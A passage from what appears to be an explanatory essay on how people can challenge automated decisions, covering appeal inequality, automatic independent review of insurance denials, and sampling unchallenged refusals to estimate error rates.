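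The method gives minorities real power, but it gives everyone else the same power. Recruiters could use it to block a page of corrections that slowed their work. Designers would have to decide whose objections matter most, and the company that pays them usually cares more about recruiters because employers buy the tool.

### Appeals for people who do not appeal

Appeals favour people with time, knowledge and confidence. Ji argues that disadvantaged people have less room for error, fewer trusted guides and less familiarity with how institutions work. A sick patient may give up on a treatment before learning that most appeals succeed. Help from a doctor, a union or an advice centre can narrow the gap, as Yurrita Semperena's interviews suggest, but it needs funding.

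Another answer is to make a second review automatic. In Medicare Advantage, if an insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer without the patient having to ask. Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and the insurance marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act have no such rule. In 2025, insurers overturned 47% of appealed refusals in Medicaid and 43% in the marketplaces, compared with 67% in Medicare Advantage. KFF reports that a government inspector suggested insurers may examine appeals more carefully when they know an outsider will see the ones they reject. The programmes differ in many other ways, so the rule may explain only part of the gap.

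This rule still helps only patients who have appealed once. To reach the others, an insurer would have to review refusals that nobody has challenged. Checking all 3.6 million from 2024 at ten minutes each would take about 600,000 hours. A random sample of 1,000 would take under 170 hours, and if 300 proved wrong, the error rate among unchallenged refusals would probably be between 27% and 33%. Reviewing the sample would correct only those 300 cases, but the insurer could also use it to find which kinds of refusal are most often wrong, and then automatically review all refusals of those kinds.

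The second reviewer would also need more than the original file. If many appeals succeed because a doctor sends a missing document, a reviewer who rereads the same incomplete request will refuse it again. An automatic review would have to start by asking the doctor for whatever is missing, so that the patient does not need to know the request was incomplete.
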